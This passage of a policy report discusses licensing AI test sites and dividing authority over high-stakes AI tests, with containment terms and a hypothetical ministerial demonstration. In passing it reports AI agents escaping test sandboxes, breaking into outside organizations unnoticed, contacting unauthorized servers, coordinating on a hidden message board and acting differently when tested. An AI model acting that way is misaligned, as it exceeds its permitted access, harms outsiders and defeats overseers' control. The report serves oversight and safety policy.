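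The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, a corrective order would matter far more than the fine. A developer reports how it manages risk, but it doesn't need the ministry's consent to train, test or release the model.

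The table shows what approval attaches to in each jurisdiction. It leaves out ordinary requirements such as building permits.

| Jurisdiction | Model or product | Test | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general approval; the NSA director decides which models are "covered", and Commerce blocked two models for a time under export law | Nothing; developers agree to tests voluntarily | Nothing for containment; rooms and computers that hold classified material need official authorization |
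| European Union | No prior approval of general-purpose models; the Commission can evaluate, restrict or recall them | Plans for sandboxes and for real-world tests of certain high-risk products | Nothing; developers of the largest models must secure their infrastructure |
| Britain | Nothing | Nothing by law; AISI approves its own tests | Nothing specific to AI |
| China | Public services, through a security assessment and filing | Nothing for internal tests | Nothing specific to AI |
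| South Korea | Nothing; developers of the largest models report on their risk management | Nothing | Nothing specific to AI |

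## Proposals to license test sites and dangerous experiments

Under a licensing system, an operator would need permission before running a dangerous test and could lose it if the site did not meet the requirements. In the United States this would probably take an act of Congress, because section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gives agencies no authority to require a license. Several proposals move partway toward licensing, but most would regulate the developer or the model, not the test site.

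### What a license could attach to

Lawmakers could require a license for the developer, the training run, the experiment or the premises. The table compares these choices, with examples from the incidents of 2026. Its entries are inferences because no such license existed.

| License for | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Weak security or slow incident response across a company, as at OpenAI in June | Testers who don't train frontier models, such as Irregular, Frontier Security and AISI |
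| The training run | A risky design before the model exists, such as OpenAI's research model trained for persistence and teamwork | Careless tests of a finished model |
| The experiment | An unusual plan, such as AISI's test with open internet access | Danger in routine work, such as the training task in which an OpenAI agent first tried to get online files through the software store |
| The premises | Faults that affect every test, such as the open connection at Irregular | Reckless plans at well-built sites; tests at unlicensed ones |

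A premises license is hard to define because a single test may run in several places. An agent's commands may run at a contractor's site while the model runs on the developer's servers, and both may be in rented data centers. A license tied to a street address would cover only part of this system. To cover all of it, the license would have to list the networks, machines, cloud accounts and shared services that the test depends on.

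Experiments are hard to license because there are so many of them. Irregular runs thousands of simulations in two or three days, so no official could review each one. A license could cover the plan for a whole series, but the regulator would then have to decide how far staff may depart from the plan without new permission.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) discusses licenses for developing a model and for releasing it widely. A release license is closer to ordinary practice, such as the approval of new drugs, but it may come too late. Someone could steal the model before release, and a company may use a model internally for months or never plan to sell it. A development license could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

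Anderljung and colleagues thought that if a model turned out to pose severe risks, further experiments on it could also need a regulator's approval, which is close to a license for dangerous tests. They would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm, and in 2023 they thought licensing might be too heavy a burden for the models of the time.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

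Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the most detailed testing bill in the U.S. Congress. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold.

The bill would require developers of covered systems to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to hand over the code, training data, model weights and details of the training. Nobody could release a covered system, even by publishing its weights, without meeting these requirements. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

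The department would have 90 days to set up the program. It would offer classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found in its model.

The bill would make testing compulsory but would not require a license or a passing result. A developer that supplied everything the department asked for could release a model even if its test results were alarming. Licensing could come later, because the energy secretary would have 360 days from enactment to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements. Setting up the program could take the first 90 days, so the department might have only about 270 days of testing to base its recommendations on. The program would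 end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill has several gaps in how it covers test sites. The department's containment protocols would only be recommendations, and nobody would have to inspect a contractor's or developer's site. The bill sets no security standard for the copies of weights that the government would receive. It covers systems made "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", so a developer might argue that a research model it never plans to sell is exempt. The threshold would also be slow to change, because a new definition would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution.

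Supporters see the bill as a start. In its sympathetic analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, values the bill mainly for the institutions it would create.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law before then. The sponsors could then reintroduce it in a Senate where Democrats hold 56 of the 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes there, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat voted for the bill, the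 sponsors would need four Republicans to pass it and 11 to override a veto by President Trump, who has dismissed calls for such rules.

Under the Frontier Act, a rival House bill, a new under secretary of commerce would authorize independent organizations to examine AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

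### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to act earlier. On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and other press accounts describe them as follows:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
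2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
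5. The government could stop a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains.

Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a defined administrative procedure, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Anthropic had recently disabled two models because of a June directive that gave no details of the government's concern.

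The second element could become a kind of site license. If a contractor such as Irregular needed a license to test models, the agency could make isolation a condition. No such condition appears in accounts of the outline, so Congress would have to add it. Otherwise the agency might license a tester for its scientific skill without checking that its network is isolated.

Outside evaluators working inside the company could help when warnings don't reach the people in charge. One with an employee's access might have heard of the OpenAI agents' message board and warned the regulator. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that evaluators are getting that much access, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Under Amodei's outline, the government holds the power to block work, so an evaluator who saw a dangerous run would still need someone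 with the authority to stop it.

Companies disagree about how much power evaluations should have over releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal, in which the evaluator can't block a release, with a framework that Anthropic published eight days later. Under Anthropic's framework, which the company compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

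### Gating critical experiments

Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI made a stricter proposal in recommendations written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The version published as Miotti (2025), *Taking control*, would require a developer to provide affirmative evidence of safety before building a system above a "danger threshold" of computing power. Government inspectors would check the evidence, and if it was inconclusive, the project could not go ahead.

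This reverses the burden of proof in the companies' voluntary policies, under which development continues until a test finds a dangerous ability. Miotti objects that testers have no complete list of dangerous abilities and no reliable test for each one, so a clean result may only mean that the tests missed something.

Miotti also proposes a second, higher threshold, initially 10²⁴ operations, above which only a new international institution could develop AI. That is one-hundredth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, so companies could not build any of the systems that the Senate bill would test. But a government could still apply the demand for evidence to larger models, because it doesn't depend on this number.

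It is harder to decide what would count as evidence of safety. Miotti suggests showing, for example, that a model can't deceive people on its own initiative or that getting past its safeguards costs more than $100,000. But the paper concedes that experts do not know how to demonstrate affirmative safety.

Miotti's proposal follows the example of nuclear regulation, which sets numerical limits on risk. Under a safety goal the US nuclear regulator adopted in 1986, a power plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of dying of cancer from other causes. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from long records of how pumps and valves fail. A new AI model has no such record, and its developer could compile one only by running the unproven model thousands of times.

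Taken literally, the rule could therefore keep a dangerous model out of the test that would reveal its danger. One solution is to require evidence about the site instead of the model. Before the first run, staff can show that the sandbox can't contact an outside server, that the monitors detect a planted violation and that the person in charge can end the run. Inspectors can check this without knowing what the model can do. They can't rule out a flaw that only the new model will find, so the site would still need several independent barriers.

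### Experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens

Anderljung and colleagues cite two cases in which the US government already requires permission at the research stage. Experimental aircraft need a certificate, and the Federal Select Agent Program regulates dangerous pathogens and toxins.

An experimental certificate allows flights before anyone has proved the aircraft safe. Under federal rules, the pilot has to stay within an assigned area until the operator has shown that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous features. The pilot can't carry paying passengers and needs special permission to fly over densely populated areas.

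A regulator can license a test of something whose danger is still unknown by setting conditions and relaxing them as evidence comes in. An AI test site could likewise start every new model offline and let it access particular download sites only after staff had read the first transcripts.

Distance protects the public from a test aircraft much better than from an AI agent. A plane tested over a desert endangers few people, while an agent with one open network connection can reach a server on another continent. A crash is also hard to miss, whereas Claude's earliest intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. And unlike an aircraft, a model might perform better because it detects that it is being tested.

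The Select Agent Program is closer to a site license. The government keeps a list of dangerous agents, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory generally must register before possessing one, and the registration covers particular agents, activities and locations. The FBI screens anyone who will have access. The laboratory needs written security and incident plans, and inspectors can visit. Some experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate approval.

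A regulator could copy this combination for AI by licensing the site and requiring separate permission for the few most dangerous tests. It would also make sense for government sites to register any developer's weights they hold.

The list of agents is much harder to copy. Microbiologists know that Ebola is dangerous before they handle it, but developers may not learn what a model can do until they test it. The regulator could instead presume that any model at least as capable as a known dangerous one is dangerous until tests show otherwise. This would bring some harmless models under the rules, but only briefly if the tests were quick.

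Microbes and model weights can both be copied, but weights are easier to copy. Microbes multiply, so a thief needs only a tiny sample, and counting vials may not reveal the loss. The thief still has to carry the sample out and grow it, which takes skill. A thief can copy model weights over a network, and every copy is perfect. Once a developer has published the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, no regulator can recall them, so registration works best while they are secret.

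Registration also doesn't guarantee that a site's staff know whether its barriers work. For about a decade, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out samples containing live anthrax spores that staff believed they had killed with radiation. A private laboratory in Maryland discovered the mistake in 2015. Irregular's tests, which were supposed to be offline, failed in a similar way. A license should therefore require a direct test of each barrier, since paperwork can repeat what staff mistakenly believe.

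### The case against licensing

The most immediate objection to licensing is delay. Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead over China, whose developers would not need an American license. To preserve the lead, Amodei proposes tighter controls on chips and on China's remote access to data centers. A site license would cause less delay than a license for each model, because the operator could get it before the model was ready and then run ordinary tests without waiting.

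In 2026, AISI's riskiest hacking tests stopped for about two months. If a regulator suspended a major site for that long and the law didn't require releases to wait for testing, developers might sell new models without testing them there. To prevent this, the regulator would need a second licensed site or the power to delay releases.

Opponents also fear that the large companies would write the rules. Hawley rejects letting AI companies do so, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI noted that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have limited the government's power to block models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest hiring independent experts, rotating regulators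 between roles and making them wait before joining a company they supervised. These measures cost money, and CAISI has $10 million a year. A site license would help a little, because an inspector can check whether a connection is open without relying on the company's opinion of its model.

Approval can mislead the public even if the regulator is honest. In the same report, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies proceed dangerously with a "stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for licenses that certify a model as safe. A site license can certify only that the site passed certain containment checks on a certain date. It should also leave the operator liable for harm, as Amodei proposes for AI regulation generally.

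Licensing may hurt small firms most, since they can't spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in revenue. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, told Amodei's readers that rules only rich laboratories can afford let incumbents shut out rivals. Anderljung and colleagues share the concern and suggest subsidies. Exempting small firms would be simpler but would leave some dangerous tests unlicensed, because the danger of a hacking test doesn't depend on the tester's revenue. Frontier Security, for example, was a startup. The government could instead let small firms rent time at a shared licensed site.

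The license must also be narrow in scope. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill in September 2026 that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that checks prescriptions. A license limited to dangerous tests would avoid that problem. It could still discourage university researchers who look for flaws in published models, and a shared test site would only partly make up for this.

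Lawmakers could instead make testing mandatory without requiring a license, roughly as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would. Officials would learn what a model can do, and could use existing powers in an emergency, without having to approve every project. This would avoid much of the delay that licensing causes and give the regulator fewer chances to grant favors.

If the law requires a license for dangerous tests but doesn't require the tests themselves, the easiest way to comply is not to test. Testing therefore has to be mandatory before licensing is introduced.

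But requiring more tests, many with safeguards off, also creates more chances for an agent to reach outsiders. A law could address this without licensing anyone, by setting isolation standards and fining operators who break them. Hawley would rely partly on liability, so that companies pay for the damage their agents cause. But fines and lawsuits come after the harm and depend on someone noticing it. At least two of the organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed. For ordinary tests, standards and fines may be enough. For a safeguards-off test of a model that is very good at hacking, a check before the first run is worth the burden, because strangers bear the risk and may never learn what happened.

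### An illustrative site license

The terms below are illustrative. No agency or lawmaker has proposed them in this form, and the deadlines are starting points for debate. The license would cover only tests in which a model with strong hacking ability has access to tools and reduced safeguards, and sites that hold the secret weights of such models.

| Subject | Term of the license |
|---|---|
| Holder | The organization that controls the test environment, even if it is a contractor or a public agency; one named person answers for compliance |
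| Coverage | Every network, host, cloud account and shared service that a test uses, including the developer's servers if the model runs there |
| Length | One year, or until a change to the barriers; a much more capable model needs a new inspection |
| Proof before opening | Inspectors try to reach an outside server from each layer; an independent team attacks a copy of the site |
| Ordinary tests | The operator tells the regulator the model, tools and network settings, and may start at once if they fit the license |
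| Exceptional tests | Separate approval for live internet access, agents that can communicate across runs, or a public demonstration; the regulator answers within five working days, and silence means no |
| Weights | Protection at RAND's SL3 or higher; a record of every copy and its deletion |
| Stopping | A person with stop authority during every run; an unexplained severe alert pauses the run within 30 minutes |
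| Reporting | Affected outsiders hear the same day, the regulator within 24 hours; a full report follows within 15 days |
| Records | The operator keeps transcripts and network logs for two years, where agents can't alter them |
| Suspension | An inspector may close the site at once, but must give written reasons within two days; the operator can appeal within ten |
| Limits of approval | The operator may not advertise the license as proof that a model is safe, and remains liable for harm |

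The 15-day deadline matches the one for serious security incidents in Anthropic's earlier framework, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That framework would also have assigned evaluators to companies, to keep companies from choosing lenient ones. The regulator could assign the independent attack team in the same way.

These terms would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, because an inspector's connection test would have found the open network. They might not have kept OpenAI's agents from getting online the first time, since the flaws were unknown. But OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorized access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an inspector could have closed the site until the company understood the access.

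AISI's test would have needed separate approval. The institute itself had judged open internet access acceptable. An outside reviewer might have agreed, but would have had a reason to ask for live monitoring.

The license would be least effective for models with public weights. A careful company would apply for a license before testing such a model's hacking ability, but someone else could download the model and test it illegally without the regulator knowing.

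## Who should be in charge of a high-stakes test or demonstration

A site license would make one person answerable for the premises, but it wouldn't settle who may start a particular run, who may stop it, or whose account of the result ministers should believe. These questions are hardest for a high-stakes demonstration, because the people who arrange one usually want it to succeed.

### Six roles

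The word "supervision" covers at least six jobs:

- Setting the standard: deciding what the test should measure, which results count as dangerous and what precautions the site needs.
- Authorizing the start: confirming that this model may run with these tools and this network access.
- Operating the site: running the machines, the network and the agent.
- Holding stop authority: ending the run at once, without asking anyone.
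- Judging the result: working out what the run showed, or whether it showed anything.
- Deciding what follows: for example, releasing, restricting or buying the model.

In its July 2026 hacking evaluation, AISI did the first five itself. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, so one organization can both operate a site and stop a test there. Authorization was the weak point, because no outsider had to approve open internet access.

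In the United States, Executive Order 14409 involves many offices but doesn't specify who authorizes a run, operates the site or stops a test. Three agencies lead the work on the standard, and the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered".

Several offices have competed for this work. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved in the response to AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his White House allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. If a test goes wrong, staff can't wait for such a dispute to end, so the parties have to assign each role before the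 test starts.

Some roles are safer in several hands. Suppose two people watch a run, and each would independently stop 80% of dangerous runs and 5% of harmless ones (the numbers are invented). The outcome depends on whether one of them can stop the run alone:

| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either person can stop the run | 96% | about 10% |
| Both have to agree | 64% | 0.25% |

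One person's doubt should be enough to stop a dangerous test, because a needless pause usually does little harm. The test should start only after everyone who has a say agrees.

### The developer

The developer knows its model best and can usually act fastest. Its engineers can monitor the model's internal activity, which an agency that connects remotely can't do. If the weights have never left the company, only the developer can find and shut down every copy.

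The developer should be able to stop a run even when someone else is in charge, because the developer answers for the damage and it would be unreasonable to hold a company responsible for a run it could not stop. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack.

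But the developer also benefits if the test continues and the result looks good. OpenAI's on-call staff let the June 27 run continue after an alert, although they may simply have misjudged it. Developers don't always notice what their agents are doing. MeriTalk describes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. A developer can operate a site and stop a run, but someone else should authorize a dangerous test and judge the result.

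### A civilian testing body

A civilian body such as CAISI or AISI doesn't sell models and has no use for a hacking tool. It can test for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and it can publish much of what it finds. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites car safety as a precedent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI has much less power and money than the highway agency, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more support.

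A civilian body can lose its independence if politicians control its leadership. In April 2026, CAISI hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as its director. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration.

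The Commerce Department gave a milder account. It said it had decided to "move in a different direction" and had chosen Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The article also reported that Burns was still being onboarded at the time.

The White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked at Anthropic, according to the Post's reporting as summarized by MeriTalk. This was a possible conflict of interest, since the center tests Anthropic's models. But the government could have checked his career before hiring him and kept him out of decisions about Anthropic.

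Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director in July after three months. A department official said the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting director.

In October, a White House official said that three of the center's senior staff would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reported that some people think the change could bring the center more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings.

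These accounts show that the center's director can lose the job within days, without a public finding of misconduct, though they include no claim that anyone changed a test result. A director in that position may hesitate to stop a demonstration that the White House wants. A fixed term would help, as would a law requiring the government to give a valid reason for removing the director. AISI needs similar protection because no statute guarantees its independence.

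### An intelligence agency

The NSA knows how skilled state hackers work and has cleared staff and classified networks, so it can test a model against secret methods that a civilian body may not be allowed to see. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models but did not say which companies were taking part in the government's program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

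The NSA breaks into foreign computers and also protects American ones. If a test reveals an unknown software flaw, the agency may want to exploit it, while the software's users would want it fixed. The government has a procedure for deciding when to disclose such flaws, but the NSA takes part in those decisions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, makes a different objection. Under the executive order, the NSA director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to check the work. If the agency's test rewards the wrong skills, for example, its judgments of individual models will repeat the mistake, and nobody else will be in a position to catch it.

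The order's wording makes the overlap hard to avoid. Section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register, directs three agencies to determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. The director must consult several other officials but doesn't need their agreement.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objects that the label isn't voluntary. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he said a developer can refuse to hand over a model but can't see or contest the benchmark behind the label. This is a fair criticism, but the problem may be limited in practice, because the NSA can't easily test an unreleased model without the developer's help and the order attaches no legal duty to the label.

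However, the NSA may have influence beyond its formal powers. On December 6, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's behind-the-scenes efforts to a secret regulatory regime. A company that expects such pressure may treat the NSA's advice during a test as an order.

The agency could supply the classified part of the standard and help interpret the results. Someone outside it with the necessary clearance should check that the test measures the right thing. Clayton's task force isn't ideal for this. As director of national intelligence, Clayton leads the group of agencies that includes the NSA. The task force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

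### The national laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories are well suited to run a site for classified tests because they have secure computers, scientists with security clearances and long experience with dangerous experiments. Los Alamos has already installed a developer's model weights on a classified network, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

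The laboratories are also customers and partners of the companies. Los Alamos uses OpenAI's o3 for research. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the Genesis Mission, a program in which 15 federal agencies work with industry, universities and the laboratories to solve scientific problems with AI. A laboratory that wants early access to a company's next model has a reason to avoid a damaging verdict on the current one.

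This matters more if the laboratory also judges the result than if it only operates the site, because an inspector can check the site's barriers. It matters especially when the questions are classified and few outsiders can review the laboratory's judgment.

### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that different organizations set the standard and check whether it is met. The Defense Department would choose outside assessors from qualified federally funded research and development centers, which do long-term research for a government sponsor. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way through its FedRAMP program.

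The proposal names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable. The added time could be a problem because, under the order, the government gets at most 30 days with a model.

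A center that is independent of developers may still not be independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, for example. If the aim is to catch the NSA's mistakes, it would make more sense to choose a center with another sponsor, or to give the testing body or Congress a say in the choice.

The government could also use private assessors. METR and Redwood Research, for example, have examined OpenAI's monitoring. But companies can limit assessors' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. An assessor who expects to need access again may soften its criticism. Technical skill alone also doesn't make an assessor a good operator, as the open network at Irregular showed.

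Assessors are most useful for judging the result. Their contract should guarantee them the complete logs and a fee that doesn't depend on their conclusions. The developer shouldn't be able to dismiss them before they report.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to a covered model after a test. Without published criteria, the public can't tell whether the government chose a partner for its security needs or its connections.

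### One international site

An international body could, in principle, keep one government from favoring its own companies. It would also give a say to countries without a frontier developer, whose citizens can also be harmed by an AI agent's mistake.

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the most ambitious version, a single international developer of advanced AI called MAGIC. Member states would require cloud companies to block training runs above a set size outside MAGIC. The site would be in a neutral place such as Singapore, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories could share the work.

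MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to build versions it could prove safe. It would move to more capable models only after succeeding, and would share the benefits among its members. This would remove the pressure to release a model before a rival does, which currently leaves little time for testing.

But MAGIC would both build the models and hold back the unsafe ones. Like a company's staff, its staff would depend on the success of the project they had to judge. The proposal also does not address whether governments would accept the ban. It concedes that including many countries could conflict with security, since each new member adds people who could leak the research.

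A more modest international body could supply observers or assessors for tests that national governments still control. Even that would require governments to share models, but AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in October whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

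### One national project

A government could also put all its most advanced AI work into a single national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to reduce the risks if the United States did so. The paper doesn't argue for or against centralization. It draws on interviews with experts and proposes seven safety features, several of which would divide authority inside the project.

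A board of technical experts would have to approve new training runs and any expansion of a system's permissions. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. A risk-monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever computing power increased by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, so the leaders would have time to act.

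The paper also proposes a channel for dissent in which concerns must be resolved, not just recorded. A representative could speak for whoever raised a concern, so that person could remain anonymous. This would help a junior engineer who noticed a problem that a senior colleague wanted to ignore.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a message, but only the NSA could send it. A test site should not copy that restriction, because a single gatekeeper could delay a warning or decide that it wasn't serious.

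These features would suit an ordinary test site too, and they don't require a national monopoly. The main difficulty is that everyone in a centralized project ultimately works for the same government. The board's legal authority would protect it only if the president couldn't replace its members as easily as CAISI's director was replaced.

### How rocket ranges separate launching from stopping

A rocket can also endanger people who never agreed to take part in a test, so the US government does not leave public safety at its launch sites to the company that built the rocket. In one accident described in RocketSTEM's *Behind the scenes of launch control*, Air Force officers sent destruct commands 70 seconds after a rocket had apparently broken up, in case any remaining pieces could endanger people.

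Ranges also have rules about who can relax a safety requirement. Under a manual from the Space Force's Space Systems Command, the power to waive many requirements generally can't be delegated below the commander of the unit that runs the range. At NASA (2023), a program that can't settle a disagreement over changing a requirement takes its case to the next higher safety official, and so on up the chain. It can't have a more senior official in its own program approve the change instead.

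The separation isn't complete. The Space Force commander who can grant a waiver is also responsible for delivering launches. According to a copy of a Wikipedia article on Knowledge (XXG), the officer responsible for public safety during a flight belongs to the range's operations group, not its safety office. But this officer doesn't work for the people whose rocket is flying, which matters most.

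Ranges have also had to settle who decides whether to stop a test when stopping is itself dangerous. During the Apollo program, launch officials wanted the launch operations director to be able to abort a flight in its first ten seconds. The astronauts objected that the director might choose a bad moment, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. Stopping an AI agent is usually safer, but not if the agent is halfway through changing a system people depend on.

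Range officers can calculate where a rocket's debris might land and agree on limits before launch. Staff at an AI test site can't predict an unfamiliar agent's behavior nearly as well, so they need simpler limits, such as a list of network addresses the agent is permitted to contact.

### A demonstration before ministers

Suppose a company has a model that is far better at hacking than any on sale. The company offers to show ministers the model finding and repairing flaws in software that hospitals use, and wants the model to have live internet access so that the demonstration is realistic. The ministers will then decide whether hospitals may use the model. If they approve it, the senior official who arranged the demonstration will run the hospital program.

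The table assigns the roles under two schemes. Both are illustrative. The first gives one official overall command, and the second divides the roles.

| Role | One chain of command | Divided authority |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Intelligence agency | Civilian testing body, with classified advice from the intelligence agency |
| Authorizing the start | The senior official | The senior official and an outside site inspector; either can refuse |
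| Operating the site | Developer | National laboratory, with the developer's engineers |
| Holding stop authority | Developer's test leader, whom the official can overrule | A safety officer from the testing body and the developer's test leader; either can stop the run, and nobody can overrule a stop |
| Judging the result | Intelligence agency | Independent assessors with the full logs |
| Deciding what follows | Ministers | Ministers, after reading the assessors' report |

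A single chain of command has advantages. Fewer people learn the company's secrets, everyone knows whose orders to follow, and the official in charge can prepare the event quickly. Ministers also know whom to blame if it goes wrong. Divided authority takes longer to arrange, and each party may assume another has checked something, as Anthropic and Irregular did. The parties can reduce that risk by signing a one-page list of who does what.

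The first disagreement is over internet access. Under the single chain of command, the official can approve it to make the demonstration look more convincing. The inspector can instead insist on a copy of a hospital's systems and a short list of permitted addresses if authority is divided. The company's argument for realism is weaker for a demonstration than for an evaluation, because testers can measure the model's abilities in advance and ministers can understand the results without watching it use the whole internet.

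Suppose the run goes ahead with a list of permitted addresses. Two hours in, with an hour left before the ministers have to leave, a monitor reports that the agent has contacted an address that isn't on the list. The developer's test leader wants to stop. One of the company's engineers thinks the address belongs to a harmless copy of an approved download site but can't confirm it.

Under the single chain, the official can order the run to continue, and has sensible reasons to do so. The alert is probably false, the ministers may not be free again for weeks, and stopping would make hospitals wait for a tool that could protect them.

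A rough calculation shows how confident the official would need to be. Suppose a needless pause costs £50,000, and letting a real intrusion continue costs £5 million. If *p* is the chance that the alert is real, the two choices have the same expected cost when:

*p* × £5,000,000 = (1 − *p*) × £50,000

This gives *p* ≈ 0.01. The official should continue only if the chance of a real problem is below about 1%, and an engineer's guess can't justify that much confidence. The figures are invented, but the official could also get the decision wrong because a needless pause would embarrass them, while most of the harm from an intrusion would fall on strangers.

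Under divided authority, either the safety officer or the test leader can pause the run, and the official can't reverse that decision despite being more senior. The official can appeal to the safety officer's superior at the testing body, as a NASA program would, but the run stays paused in the meantime. The official can also ask for a pause if the other two have missed a danger.

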